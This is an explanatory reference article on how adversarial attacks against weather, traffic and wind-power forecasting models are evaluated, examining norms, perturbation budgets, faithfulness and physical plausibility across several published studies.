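# How adversarial perturbations of spatiotemporal data are judged: closeness, faithfulness and realism

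## What is being judged when a forecasting model is attacked?

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model's output wrong. Researchers first described such changes for image classifiers, where a photograph that looks untouched gets a wrong label. They have since applied the idea to models that forecast wind power, traffic and weather, where it is much less obvious what counts as a successful attack. A forecast can be wrong by a little or a lot, in one town or across a continent. The altered input can also look odd in ways that have little to do with how far it is from the original. Researchers therefore judge these attacks on several criteria at once.

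### Fields, forecasts and perturbations

Spatiotemporal data are measurements indexed by place and time, such as the air temperature at every point of a grid every six hours, or the speed of the cars passing each of several hundred road sensors every five minutes. Each global weather state used in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) holds more than five million values, spread over 65,160 grid points.

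Here, a forecasting model is a function g that takes a window of recent fields, X, and returns a window of future ones, g(X). For one variable on a grid of r rows and c columns, a window of T time steps is a block of T × r × c numbers. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that take twelve past steps and return the next twelve all at once. GenCast, a weather model from Google, takes only two states, twelve hours apart, and predicts the next one. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own predictions as input, so a change to the starting states passes through the model repeatedly.

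The attacker replaces the input X with X + δ. The perturbation δ has the same shape as X, with one number (often zero) for every place and time. The attack happens while the model is in use and leaves the model and its parameters unchanged. Nearly all attacks also limit the size of δ, by some stated measure, to a maximum called the perturbation budget, usually written ε.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

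Attacks on classifiers have two kinds of goal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) illustrates them with a picture of a cat. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the picture a particular wrong label, such as "dog", while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives it any label other than "cat". *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) points out that this division does not transfer directly to models that output a number, and proposes three kinds of goal instead. Y denotes the values that actually occur later, and L denotes a loss, meaning any measure of the distance between two forecasts.

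- An untargeted attack picks the allowed δ that makes L(g(X + δ), Y) as large as possible. The attacker wants the forecast to be bad and does not control how bad, which risks a forecast so absurd that somebody notices.
- A semi-targeted attack also does damage, but inside limits. In one example the attacker requires every forecast value to land between 0.5 and 0.7. Pushing the forecast as far as possible in one direction, up or down, counts as semi-targeted too.
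- A targeted attack makes L(g(X + δ), Y′) as small as possible, where Y′ is the adversarial target, a forecast that the attacker has written in advance.

The untargeted formula requires Y, but the attacker acts before Y is known, since Y is tomorrow's weather or the next hour's traffic. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) replaces Y with the model's own forecast plus a little random noise. Deng and colleagues instead define an untargeted attack by its distance from the original forecast g(X). This definition is not equivalent to the formula with Y, because an attack could move a poor forecast a long way and happen to bring it nearer to what then occurred. Such an attack would succeed under Deng and colleagues' definition but fail under the formula. A targeted attack avoids the problem because it needs only Y′.

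The target can also be local. Deng and colleagues take the original forecast and change it only at chosen places and times, so the target everywhere else is the forecast the model would have made anyway. Their motivating case is a false forecast of heavy rain over Iowa, which might lead farmers to delay planting and so move agricultural markets in the attacker's favour. However, the model may not be able to produce the chosen target. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) deals with the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones, which a program called TempestExtremes extracts from the fields forecast by GraphCast, another AI weather model. The paper warns that a forecast containing the desired track may not be one that GraphCast can produce from any feasible change to its two input states.

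Some attacks on weather models have no target forecast Y′. Imgrund and colleagues choose a region and a quantity, then push that quantity as far as the perturbation budget allows, for instance by raising the lowest predicted wind speed around London. They speak of targets, but in the scheme of Heinrich and colleagues this is closer to a semi-targeted attack. Because no target value is set beforehand, the attack can't be graded by how closely the forecast matches one.

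The attacker's access to the model also has to be specified. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and all its parameters, and can therefore calculate how the forecast would respond to a small change in each input value and adjust all the values together. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. "Grey-box" covers the cases in between, but authors use the term differently. Heinrich and colleagues use it to mean limited knowledge of the model. Liu and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the whole model and lacks only the future values, which most other authors would call white-box.

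White-box access is a fairly ordinary assumption for weather models, though it would be generous in many areas of security. The developers of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and several other leading models have published them, parameters included. Deng and colleagues add that a white-box test shows the worst case. Black-box attacks are also slow when the target is a forecasting centre's live system. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries, very few for such an attack, would take 500 days against a model that runs once every twelve hours.

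### The rule inherited from images

The usual way of judging an attack goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label, measuring size by the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes). In one set of pictures, the network called every altered image an ostrich, though the alterations were hard to see. The size of a change does not by itself explain why the network fails. On handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly after heavy random noise had made them barely readable, while far smaller changes designed to cause errors reduced accuracy to zero.

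Under the rule that came out of this work, an attack succeeds if a small change to the input produces a wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with two pictures that seem identical to the human eye but get different outputs. The rule works well for images because the size of a change is a proxy for whether people would notice it, and because a small change leaves the original label correct. As Szegedy and colleagues put it, a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image," so no one needs to check the label again.

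The rule has critics even for images. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small, and argue that invisibility matters only if somebody is looking for a difference. For example, a pirate who streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind a visibly altered picture. Depending on the situation, an attacker may need an input that nobody can tell from the original, one that keeps the original's content, one that merely looks like a real input, or one that carries some required content, or may face no restriction at all. They object that researchers assumed the first of these without saying who the attacker was.

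The rule is even harder to apply to forecasts, because they have no label to flip. An attack can change a temperature forecast by a tenth of a degree or by ten degrees, and how large a change counts as success depends on someone's purpose. Imgrund and colleagues use a threshold from meteorology (deviations beyond the 99th percentile of yearly extremes) to decide whether an attack has worked. A forecast also has many more parts than a label. In one experiment by Deng and colleagues, the model returns twelve daily values for each of 1,320 locations, or 15,840 values in total, and the attacker wants to alter at most the twelve for a single city. The result therefore also includes any changes to the other 15,828 values.

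No person inspects every field, either. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system. Software does most of the inspection, checking whether a reading is consistent with others nearby in space and time and whether it lies within a reasonable range of the best available estimate. A norm that approximates human vision therefore models the wrong kind of inspection. People still play some part, though, and the attack in *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is designed partly around a meteorologist who might notice fields evolving strangely.

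A perturbation can also disrupt the dependence between neighbouring values. To take an example made up for this reference, suppose an attacker warms a hundred grid points by one degree each. If the points are scattered at random, the temperature map shows isolated spikes, but if they are side by side, it shows a slightly warmer patch of air. Every common norm gives the two perturbations the same size, because it does not depend on where the changes are. A patch can still look unnatural at its edges. Arif and colleagues show that without a smoothness constraint, their perturbation appears as a clearly visible block over the targeted area.

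An image classifier should label whatever is in the photograph it receives, but a weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere that is wrong by some amount at every grid point. An attacker can hide changes within that uncertainty. The uncertainty also makes the original input less suitable as a fixed reference, because an altered input close to it may be nearer to the true atmosphere or further from it, and the norm of the change is the same in both cases. It is also not obvious that the correct weather forecast stays the same when the starting state changes slightly.

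### Where a weather input comes from

That estimate comes from data assimilation, which combines observations with a short-range forecast to work out the current state of the atmosphere. The forecast is needed because observations are unevenly distributed and contain errors, as ECMWF's *Fact sheet* notes. Forecasters make it from the previous estimate, then adjust it towards the new observations in a way that respects physical laws. ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* describes the combination as a weighted average, with weights that depend on the error of the forecast (the background error) and the error of the measurements (the observation error). In a made-up example with one grid point, the forecast is 10 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives 12.4 °C (this reference's own calculation),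 which is much closer to the more reliable thermometer reading. Real systems do this for millions of linked values at once. The result, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. When a centre applies one assimilation system to decades of old observations, the product is a reanalysis. ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, is the usual training data for AI weather models and supplies most of the data in the attacks below.

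Attack experiments on weather models therefore alter gridded fields of this kind, not instrument readings. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they perturb the state produced by assimilation, whereas a real attacker would control some of the observations that go into it.

### Three criteria and five studies

In a paper first posted in May 2025, Deng and colleagues replace the image rule with three criteria. Closeness requires the altered input to differ little from the original. Faithfulness requires the forecast to do what the attacker intended, and it has two parts. In-target faithfulness is how near the attacked forecast comes to the adversarial target at the chosen places and times, and out-target faithfulness is how little the forecast changes everywhere else. Statistical realism, which they call "geospatio-temporal realisticness", requires the altered input to keep the original's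 autocorrelation, the degree to which values near each other in space or time resemble one another.

The list leaves out physical plausibility, meaning whether the altered input and the resulting forecast could occur under the laws governing the system. An altered temperature field can be as smooth as the original and still be impossible given the accompanying wind and pressure fields. Two of the studies below address physical plausibility in different ways.

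In the oldest of the five, Liu and colleagues attacked Graph WaveNet, a model that passes information between neighbouring sensors in a road network. They used speeds recorded every five minutes by 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area and 207 in Los Angeles County. Their attacker has access to the model but not to the future speeds, and alters the readings of a tenth of the sensors. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it aims to make the forecast worse for the whole network. Earlier work on energy forecasts had mostly ignored the spatial side of the data, and work on traffic had mostly been untargeted like this, so researchers in both areas had little reason to examine what happened outside a target.

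Deng and colleagues run a white-box, targeted attack on two weather models. They trained CLCRN, a graph-based model, on daily temperature and precipitation for 1,320 North American locations from NLDAS, a gridded land-surface dataset. They also adapted NVIDIA's FourCastNet to forecast a single variable (temperature or incoming sunlight) and retrained it on a coarse version of ERA5 with 5.625° grid spacing. The attacker wants to change the forecast at one city, or at one grid cell and its eight neighbours, without changing it elsewhere.

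Imgrund and colleagues study a white-box attacker who slightly alters the two ERA5 states, on a one-degree grid, from which GenCast starts. The attacker aims to fabricate a forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain at a chosen place two days ahead, or to hide a real event such as Hurricane Katrina. GenCast builds each forecast from random noise, so two runs on the same input differ, and Imgrund and colleagues score the median of five runs.

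In December 2025, Arif and colleagues presented WAAPO, a white-box, targeted attack that changes the initial conditions of FourCastNet, again with ERA5 data. The target is a whole future weather state chosen by the attacker. In one demonstration, WAAPO steers the 24-hour forecast towards the conditions of hour 120. It can confine the perturbation to one variable or one region, and it penalises unrealistic values and abrupt transitions. WAAPO attacks the published FourCastNet, which covers the globe with 721 by 1,440 points and many variables, whereas *FABLE* uses a retrained version with 2,048 points and one variable.

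The last study, *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026), looks for changes to the atmosphere that would reduce extreme rain in a region. Its purpose is weather control rather than deception. Ueyama and colleagues use GenCast, with full access to its workings, on all 219 extreme rain events of 2022 that pass their threshold in WeatherBench2, a standard collection of weather data. They change only temperature and wind, twelve hours after the forecast begins. They test physical plausibility directly, because a weather intervention is useless unless the real atmosphere would respond as the model does. As a baseline, they run the attack of Imgrund and colleagues on the same events.

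## How small must the change to the input be?

Evaluators usually measure closeness with a norm, which reduces the perturbation δ to a single number. That number depends on the norm, the units of the data and how many values the evaluator averages over, and published attacks differ in all three. Some perturbations reported as small are large at the locations they change.

### Three norms on one small grid

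For a perturbation made up of d values, δ₁ to δ_d, the usual norms are:

- L1 = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the root of the summed squares.
- L-infinity = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|.

Here are all three for a temperature map of four rows and four columns, with numbers made up for this reference.

| Perturbation | Cells changed | L1 (°C) | L2 (°C) | L-infinity (°C) |
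|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C in every cell | 16 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 °C in one cell | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 °C in one cell | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The faint warming of the whole map is the same size as the 2 °C spike under L2 and the 8 °C spike under L1, but under L-infinity it is the smallest perturbation in the table. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can therefore change every cell by up to the cap, since changing more cells doesn't make the perturbation any larger. With an L1 or L2 budget, the attacker can make a large change in one cell by leaving most of the others unchanged.

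These differences grow with the size and resolution of the data. A global weather state of five million values, each moved by 0.5 units, has an L-infinity norm of 0.5 and an L2 norm of about 1,118 (this reference's own calculation). The same patch of warm air covers sixteen times as many cells on a quarter-degree grid as on a one-degree grid, so its L1 norm is sixteen times larger and its L2 norm four times larger, while its L-infinity norm stays the same.

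Adjusting for the number of values, d, removes most of this effect. L1 divided by d is the mean absolute change, and L2 divided by √d is the root-mean-square change. But every unchanged cell lowers these averages, so the 2 °C spike in the table has a mean absolute change of only 0.125 °C.

### Limits on how many places may change

When an attacker can reach only some of the instruments, authors count the places changed, because none of the norms above describes this limit. They often call this count an "L0 norm", although it is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count unchanged.

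In their traffic attack, Liu and colleagues combine a count with a limit on size. They mark the sensors under attack, which they call victim nodes, with ones on the diagonal of a matrix S, and require

‖S‖₀ ≤ η and ‖(X′ − X)·S‖ ≤ ε,

where X′ is the altered input, η is the number of victim nodes allowed and ε is the perturbation budget. Their reason for the count is practical: a road network draws on hundreds of sensors and thousands of devices in vehicles, and tampering with all of them at once would be too expensive. Their η, a tenth of the sensors, comes to about 32 in the Bay Area and 21 in Los Angeles County.

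This limit is less strict than it looks. The attack chooses the sensors where a change would do the most damage, and the choice can differ from one time to the next. An attacker who alters 32 readings at a time may therefore need access to many more sensors over a day. Each reading can also change by a large amount. Liu and colleagues scale speeds to run from 0 to 1 and set ε to 0.5, which is half the range. If, for illustration, the recorded speeds ran from 0 to 80 miles per hour, the attacker could turn a reading of 65 into 25. A change of this size on a free-flowing road hardly fits their description of the constraint as "human imperceptible".

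The limit on how many locations an attack can alter may also change when other researchers reuse the attack. Deng and colleagues adapted the traffic attack to weather data as one of their baselines, and let it alter 990 of 1,320 locations in one dataset and 1,536 of 2,048 in the other. Both limits are 75% of the locations, compared with 10% in the original, so they no longer represent an attacker with limited access.

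### A budget without units means nothing

Weather variables come in different units, so a single cap on the raw numbers makes little sense. A cap of 1 would permit a change of one kelvin in temperature, which a forecaster might care about, but only one pascal in a surface pressure of roughly 100,000. Most authors therefore standardise the data first, subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one cap can apply to every variable. The cyclone-track attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, for instance, clips the changes to wind, pressure and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) at three standard deviations.

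Standardised numbers look small, and they have to be converted to physical units to show how large a change they permit. Deng and colleagues allow their own attack, FABLE, to change any value by up to 2.5 standard deviations. For temperature in their ERA5 data, they report a closeness score of 0.0087. That dataset's standard deviation is 21.05 K, so the cap is about 53 K and the score is about 0.18 K (this reference's own conversions).

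The cap and the score differ by a factor of nearly 300 because the cap limits the largest change to any single value, while the score appears to be an average. Deng and colleagues define closeness as the L1 norm, which is a sum, but their printed scores make sense only as means. The FGSM baseline changes every value by the same amount in a single step, and it scores exactly 0.1000 on both temperature datasets, although one has 1,320 locations and the other 2,048. A sum would have differed between the two.

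An average change of 0.18 K is only about a tenth of the attacked model's own mean error of 1.84 K, but many different perturbations have that average. An input window holds twelve maps of 2,048 cells, or 24,576 values. A score of 0.0087 could come from changing every value by 0.18 K, or from changing about 85 values by the full 53 K and leaving the rest unchanged (this reference's own calculation).

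The cap is even looser because Deng and colleagues compute the standard deviation over all locations and times together. The standard deviation of 21 K therefore mostly reflects the differences between the tropics and the poles and between summer and winter. The middle half of all temperatures in the dataset spans only 27 K, so the 53 K cap is nearly twice that range. The same cap applies to a tropical island where the temperature barely changes over the year.

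The same conversion isn't possible for their other temperature dataset, NLDAS. The summary statistics table lists a standard deviation of 38.33 K, but the minimum, quartiles, mean and maximum in the same table imply a standard deviation of at most about 31 K (this reference's own calculation). The printed figure must therefore be an error or describe different data, so the NLDAS scores are best left in standardised units.

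### FABLE's closeness scores

Deng and colleagues compared FABLE with five other ways of altering the input, all under the same cap of 2.5. TAAOWPF is the wind-power attack of Heinrich and colleagues, which improves the perturbation over many small steps. STPGD is the traffic attack. ALA comes from work on renewable-energy forecasts and adapts its step size. The other two are FGSM and random noise. For random noise, the attacker tries several random perturbations and keeps the one whose forecast is nearest to the target. The table gives the closeness scores in standardised units, where lower means closer to the original.

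| Method | NLDAS temperature | NLDAS precipitation | ERA5 temperature | ERA5 sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.0140 | 0.0454 | 0.0087 | 0.0024 |
| ALA | 0.0149 | 0.1258 | 0.0207 | 0.0050 |
| STPGD | 0.0273 | 0.2264 | 0.0226 | 0.0065 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.0348 | 0.2670 | 0.0210 | 0.0128 |
| FGSM | 0.1000 | 0.0753 | 0.1000 | 0.0818 |
| Random noise | 0.0622 | 0.9273 | 0.1709 | 0.1535 |

The cap is a poor guide to how much an attack changes the input. On ERA5 temperature, the scores range from 0.0087 to 0.1709, a twentyfold difference, even though every method had the same cap. A paper that states only its cap therefore omits most of what a reader needs to know about the size of the change.

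FABLE has the lowest score on all four datasets. On NLDAS temperature it beats ALA by only 6%, while on ERA5 temperature its score is less than half of ALA's. FGSM comes second on precipitation, although it is one of the two worst methods elsewhere. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the skew of rainfall data, in which many values are at or near zero and a few are very large, so multi-step methods need big changes to move a forecast from ordinary to extreme.

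Perturbing fewer locations doesn't reliably improve closeness either. STPGD resembles TAAOWPF but leaves a quarter of the locations unchanged. It scores better on three datasets but slightly worse on ERA5 temperature, perhaps because it has to change the other locations more to compensate.

Part of FABLE's lead comes from a penalty in its objective. FABLE uses a wavelet transform to split the input into smooth large-scale patterns and fine-scale detail, then alters these components. The penalty applies to those changes, whereas the other methods are limited only by the cap. When Deng and colleagues ran FABLE on NLDAS temperature without the penalty, its score rose from 0.0135 to 0.0301, about twice ALA's score and not far below TAAOWPF's. In this test, then, the low score came more from the penalty than from the wavelets. A fairer comparison would add a similar penalty to the other attacks.

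### When the average includes cells nobody changed

Arif and colleagues measure the size of their WAAPO perturbations against random noise. Earlier tests of FourCastNet had added noise to the starting state, drawn independently for every value and scaled by 0.3, and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the normal one. Arif and colleagues divide the L2 norm of their perturbation by the L2 norm of such noise:

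ratio = ‖δ‖₂ / ‖0.3 × noise‖₂.

They report a ratio of 0.105 for a perturbation confined to a patch over South America and 0.565 for one that covers the globe but alters only surface temperature. Both ratios are below 1, and they conclude that perturbations smaller than random noise can change the forecast far more than the noise does.

But the noise covers everything and the perturbations don't. FourCastNet's input in this experiment has 20 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, or 20,764,800 values. Noise of 0.3 standard deviations in each of them has an L2 norm of about 0.3 × √20,764,800 ≈ 1,367. WAAPO concentrates its change in a small part of that space, so the more telling quantity is the root-mean-square change over the cells it alters (this reference's own calculation):

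- The patch has an L2 norm of 0.105 × 1,367 ≈ 144. Spread over 200 × 300 = 60,000 cells, that is 144 / √60,000 ≈ 0.59 standard deviations.
- The single variable has an L2 norm of 0.565 × 1,367 ≈ 772. Spread over 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 cells, that is 772 / √1,038,240 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations.

So where WAAPO changes the input, the changes are about 2 times as large as the noise over the patch and 2.5 times as large over the globe. If a standard deviation is about 21 K, as in Deng and colleagues' ERA5 data, typical changes are around 12 K over the patch and 16 K over the globe, while the noise would be about 6 K.

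The calculation assumes that the noise is in standard deviations, the natural reading for a model with standardised inputs, although Arif and colleagues don't give the unit. It also assumes that the patch experiment changes only temperature, as their description of "localized temperature perturbations" suggests. If the patch covered all 20 variables, the typical change would drop to about 0.13 standard deviations, less than the noise.

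Under the more likely reading, the ratio does not show that a smaller change had a larger effect, because the perturbation is smaller in total but larger in the cells it changes. FourCastNet may still be much more sensitive to designed changes than to random ones. Showing this would require adding noise of the same size to the same cells and looking at single forecasts, because averaging many noisy runs cancels some of the effect of the noise.

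WAAPO also has no perturbation budget in the usual sense. Its penalties for unrealistic values and abrupt transitions apply to the weather state after the change. A value counts as unrealistic only if it exceeds the largest one in a five-day forecast, so a cold region could warm a great deal before its temperature exceeded that global maximum.

### A budget based on the error already in the input

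Imgrund and colleagues limit a perturbation by how much it adds to the error already in the weather analysis. For each variable, such as temperature at one level of the atmosphere, the perturbation must have a mean of zero across all grid points and a standard deviation of at most ε. After each step of the attack, they subtract the mean and, if the standard deviation exceeds ε, shrink every change by the same factor.

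They derive ε by assuming an attacker who controls a single polar-orbiting satellite. About 100 meteorological satellites supply data to ECMWF's assimilation system, so an average satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. That error is usually larger than the background error, so they use the background error as a cautious substitute and limit the increase in noise to 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. They estimate the background error by comparing a one-step GenCast forecast with the analysis for the same time.

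A limit of 0.25% sounds minute, but it is the increase in the total noise, and noise does not add up in a simple way. When two errors are independent, their variances add, and Imgrund and colleagues use this rule in their own analysis of detection. If σ is the standard deviation of the background error, the total after the attack is √(σ² + ε²). Setting that equal to 1.0025σ gives

ε = σ × √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.071σ.

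The perturbation can therefore be about 7% as large as the background error, or 28 times 0.25% (this reference's own calculation). For small increases in noise, the permitted perturbation grows with the square root of the increase, so an attacker who accepts only a quarter of the extra noise can still use a perturbation half as large.

The paper's wording could also mean that the perturbation's own standard deviation is 0.25% of the background error. However, Ueyama and colleagues ran the same attack with ε = 0.07 and say they followed the original implementation. They give the value "in normalized units" without saying that the unit is the background error. The match is therefore not conclusive, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

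The same arithmetic helps explain the claim in Imgrund and colleagues' abstract that the perturbations "change less than 0.1 % of the measurements". The figure seems to come from the experiments, where an average noise increase of about 0.08% or less was enough to fabricate an extreme event. An increase of 0.08% corresponds to a perturbation of about 4% of the background error, possibly at every grid point. Read literally, the claim would mean altering at most about 5,000 of the five million values in a weather state, but the method imposes no such limit. Its budget restricts only the mean and the spread, and the paper explains that changes across the whole globe are feasible because a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every grid point about twice a day.

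If the background error in surface temperature were 1 K (a made-up value), the full budget would allow a typical change of 0.07 K. This budget is far stricter than those in the other weather attacks. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that a defender would rarely detect the perturbations needed to produce an extreme forecast.

Still, the budget limits only the spread over the whole planet, not the change at any one place. With 65,160 grid points, an attacker who put the entire budget into one point could change its value by about 255ε, or 18 times the standard deviation of the background error, and offset this with an imperceptible shift everywhere else (this reference's own calculation). Nothing suggests that the actual perturbations look like this, but the rule permits it. The zero-mean requirement is just as loose locally, since slight cooling over the oceans can balance warming over one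 country. Imgrund and colleagues also average the background error over all grid points, although some regions have many more observations than others. A perturbation that falls within the uncertainty over a remote ocean may therefore stand out over a densely observed continent. Adding an L-infinity cap, scaled to the local background error, would deal with both problems.

### Are norms worth keeping?

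Norms are still used in this field partly because they are easy to use. An attacker can enforce an L-infinity cap by clipping any change that exceeds it, and an L2 cap by scaling down the whole perturbation. An evaluator can compute either norm without knowing anything about meteorology or traffic. Evaluators can also compare two attacks that use the same data, units and cap to see which is more effective.

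That condition often fails. The budgets of 2.5 in Deng and colleagues, 0.5 in Liu and colleagues and 0.25% in Imgrund and colleagues can't be ranked as printed. Sizes may not match even within one paper. Ueyama and colleagues cap the rival attack at ε = 0.07 but not their own method. They set how strongly their method steers the forecast, and that determines the size of the perturbation.

Norms are also what makes proofs possible. Liu and colleagues prove that the squared change in the traffic model's output is at most

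(λβC)^(2L) × ε² × η,

where λ limits the size of the model's weights, β limits how steeply its internal functions respond, C is the largest number of neighbours of any sensor, and L is the number of layers. According to this formula, doubling the number of victim nodes doubles the bound, while doubling the change allowed at each one quadruples it. No one could derive such a result from a requirement that the input "look natural". The bound may be very loose, however. With made-up values of λβ = 1, five neighbours and three layers, the first factor is already 15,625.

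Deng and colleagues prove that altering only the fine detail of a signal keeps it closer to the original, in L2, than altering only the smooth part. But the theorem assumes that the changes to the detail are smaller, and because their wavelet transform preserves the L2 norm, that assumption is equivalent to the conclusion. They justify the assumption by arguing that changes tend to be proportional to the components themselves, and that the detail components are usually small. Yet FABLE is designed to allow larger changes to the detail.

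A norm can also depend on the grid. On a grid with equal spacing in latitude and longitude, points are closer together near the poles, and a plain norm counts each of them equally. A cell at 60° north covers half the area of a cell at the equator, so the same change over the same area of atmosphere adds about twice as much to the L1 norm there. Imgrund and colleagues found that targets farther from the equator need somewhat more noise, and they suspect that the uneven grid is the cause. Weighting each cell by its area would remove this effect from the norm, though the model would still receive the uneven grid.

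Deciding what the limit should be is harder. Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons must offer at least one convincing example of an attack to which the rules apply. They don't demand a full account of the system, but they regard an honest attempt, even a rough outline, as "the bare minimum". Imgrund and colleagues best meet that standard, because they start from one satellite and work out what its operator could change, although the step from satellite readings to grid values is approximate. The victim-node limit of Liu and colleagues also corresponds to a recognisable attacker, one with access to some of the sensors, but their limit of half the speed range doesn't. Deng and colleagues want closeness so that the altered input escapes detection, but they choose the cap of 2.5 because it reasonably balances hitting the target, leaving other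 forecasts alone and keeping the input close. That is a sensible way to tune an attack, but it doesn't identify anyone who could change a temperature by 53 K without being noticed.

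## Could the altered input occur in the physical world?

In the comparison of six attacks, FABLE's lowest closeness score was 0.0024, on the ERA5 sunlight data, equivalent to an average change of about 0.9 watts per square metre. Yet any change to this variable is physically impossible, because ERA5's code for it, TISR, stands for the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, above all clouds, which is determined by date, time and location. The statistics reported by Deng and colleagues fit this reading. Their largest six-hour total is equivalent to 1,290 watts per square metre, more than the ground ever receives over six hours. An evaluator could therefore recalculate the whole field and find every alteration, however small (the conversions and the inference are this reference's own).

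This kind of check tests whether a field is consistent with the laws governing the system, not whether an attacker could produce it with the sensors they control. A field can meet either condition without meeting the other. Yesterday's weather map is consistent with the laws of physics, but an attacker who controls one satellite couldn't turn today's map into it. A faulty thermometer can report 40 °C in a snowstorm, even though the air there couldn't be that hot.

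For weather control, the change has to happen in the air itself. Ueyama and colleagues leave humidity out of their perturbations because they expect any equipment to operate over thinly populated ocean, where evaporation would quickly replace any moisture the equipment removed.

### Changing the input and changing what produces it

Malware researchers faced the problem of reachability earlier. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, the numbers a model receives, from the problem space, the real objects those numbers describe. For example, one detector of malicious Android apps receives a list of ones and zeros that record which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. An attacker can calculate which entries to flip, but then has to build a working app that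 produces the new list. Adding one component may require adding others, which flip entries the attacker didn't choose. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes "side-effect features". Images are an easy case because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

In weather forecasting, the observations belong to the problem space, and data assimilation turns them into the grid that the model receives. Here too, changing an observation can have side effects. In the earlier one-point example, the short-range forecast had a typical error of 2 °C and the thermometer 1 °C. If the thermometer reads 1 °C too high, the analysis at that point rises by 0.8 °C. If a neighbouring point has no thermometer, and its forecast error is equally large and has a correlation of 0.5 with the error at the first point, a forecast that is too cold at one point is probably too cold at the other. The assimilation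 system therefore warms the neighbour by 0.4 °C (this reference's own calculation). An attacker who controls only this thermometer can scale both changes up or down but can't alter their two-to-one ratio, and so can't warm the first point alone.

The same holds for larger systems. When assimilation is approximately linear, the perturbation on the grid is

δ = K × (change in the observations),

where the matrix K holds the weights that the system gives to each observation. An attacker who controls m readings can therefore vary δ in at most m independent ways. Attacks that work directly on the grid have no such restriction.

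Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack on the numbers that represent them exists. The reverse doesn't follow unless the attacker can also produce every permitted change to the numbers. They add that turning the strongest attack on the numbers into a real object can weaken it but never strengthen it. For weather, a failed attack on the gridded data would therefore have been reassuring, while a successful one shows only that the model is vulnerable to a change that someone may or may not be able to cause.

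Imgrund and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. They reply that their attacker only adds noise, that the budget is conservative, and that they considered what an attacker could influence at every grid point. These are good reasons to accept the perturbation's size and global reach, but they don't show that the data from one satellite could produce the particular pattern the attack needs, across more than 75 values at each grid point. Imgrund and colleagues also point to new forecasting systems that take in observations directly. With such a system, an attacker could calculate how each observation affects the forecast, and an evaluator could limit the perturbation to the readings the attacker controls.

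An attacker must also keep the false data consistent over time. If a model reads the past twelve steps, each field appears in twelve successive input windows. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) objects that existing attacks compute a separate perturbation for every window, so the same reading may need a different false value each time. It instead requires the perturbations to agree wherever windows overlap. An attack on a single forecast avoids this problem, but forecasting centres keep issuing new forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to sustain the deception until someone acted on it.

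### A relation that a perturbation can break

Even an attacker with control of every instrument would have to respect the relations between variables to produce a plausible state. One of them, hydrostatic balance, links temperature to the height of pressure levels. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so the layer between two given pressures is thicker when it is warm. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) uses this relation as one of four checks on the physical consistency of AI weather forecasts. Written for thickness in metres, it is

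thickness = (R / g) × T × ln(p_bottom / p_top),

where R is the gas constant for dry air (287 J/kg/K), g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), T is the layer's average temperature in kelvin with a correction for moisture, and the two p's are the pressures at the bottom and top of the layer.

The layer between 850 and 500 hectopascals (hPa), about 1.5 to 5.5 km above sea level, is 4,114 m thick at an average temperature of 265 K. If an attacker warms it by 5 K but leaves the heights of the pressure levels unchanged, the temperatures imply a thickness of 4,192 m while the heights still give 4,114 m. The altered state is internally inconsistent because the two thicknesses differ by 78 m (this reference's own calculation).

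The attacker could repair the mismatch by raising the 500 hPa level by 78 m over the warmed area, but the level would then slope down at the area's edges. Large-scale winds away from the equator depend on such slopes through a second relation, geostrophic balance, in which the force from pressure differences offsets the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 45° latitude, a drop of 78 m over 500 km corresponds to a wind of about 15 metres per second (this reference's own calculation). To be consistent, the perturbation therefore has to change temperature and height over the warmed area and wind around its edges.

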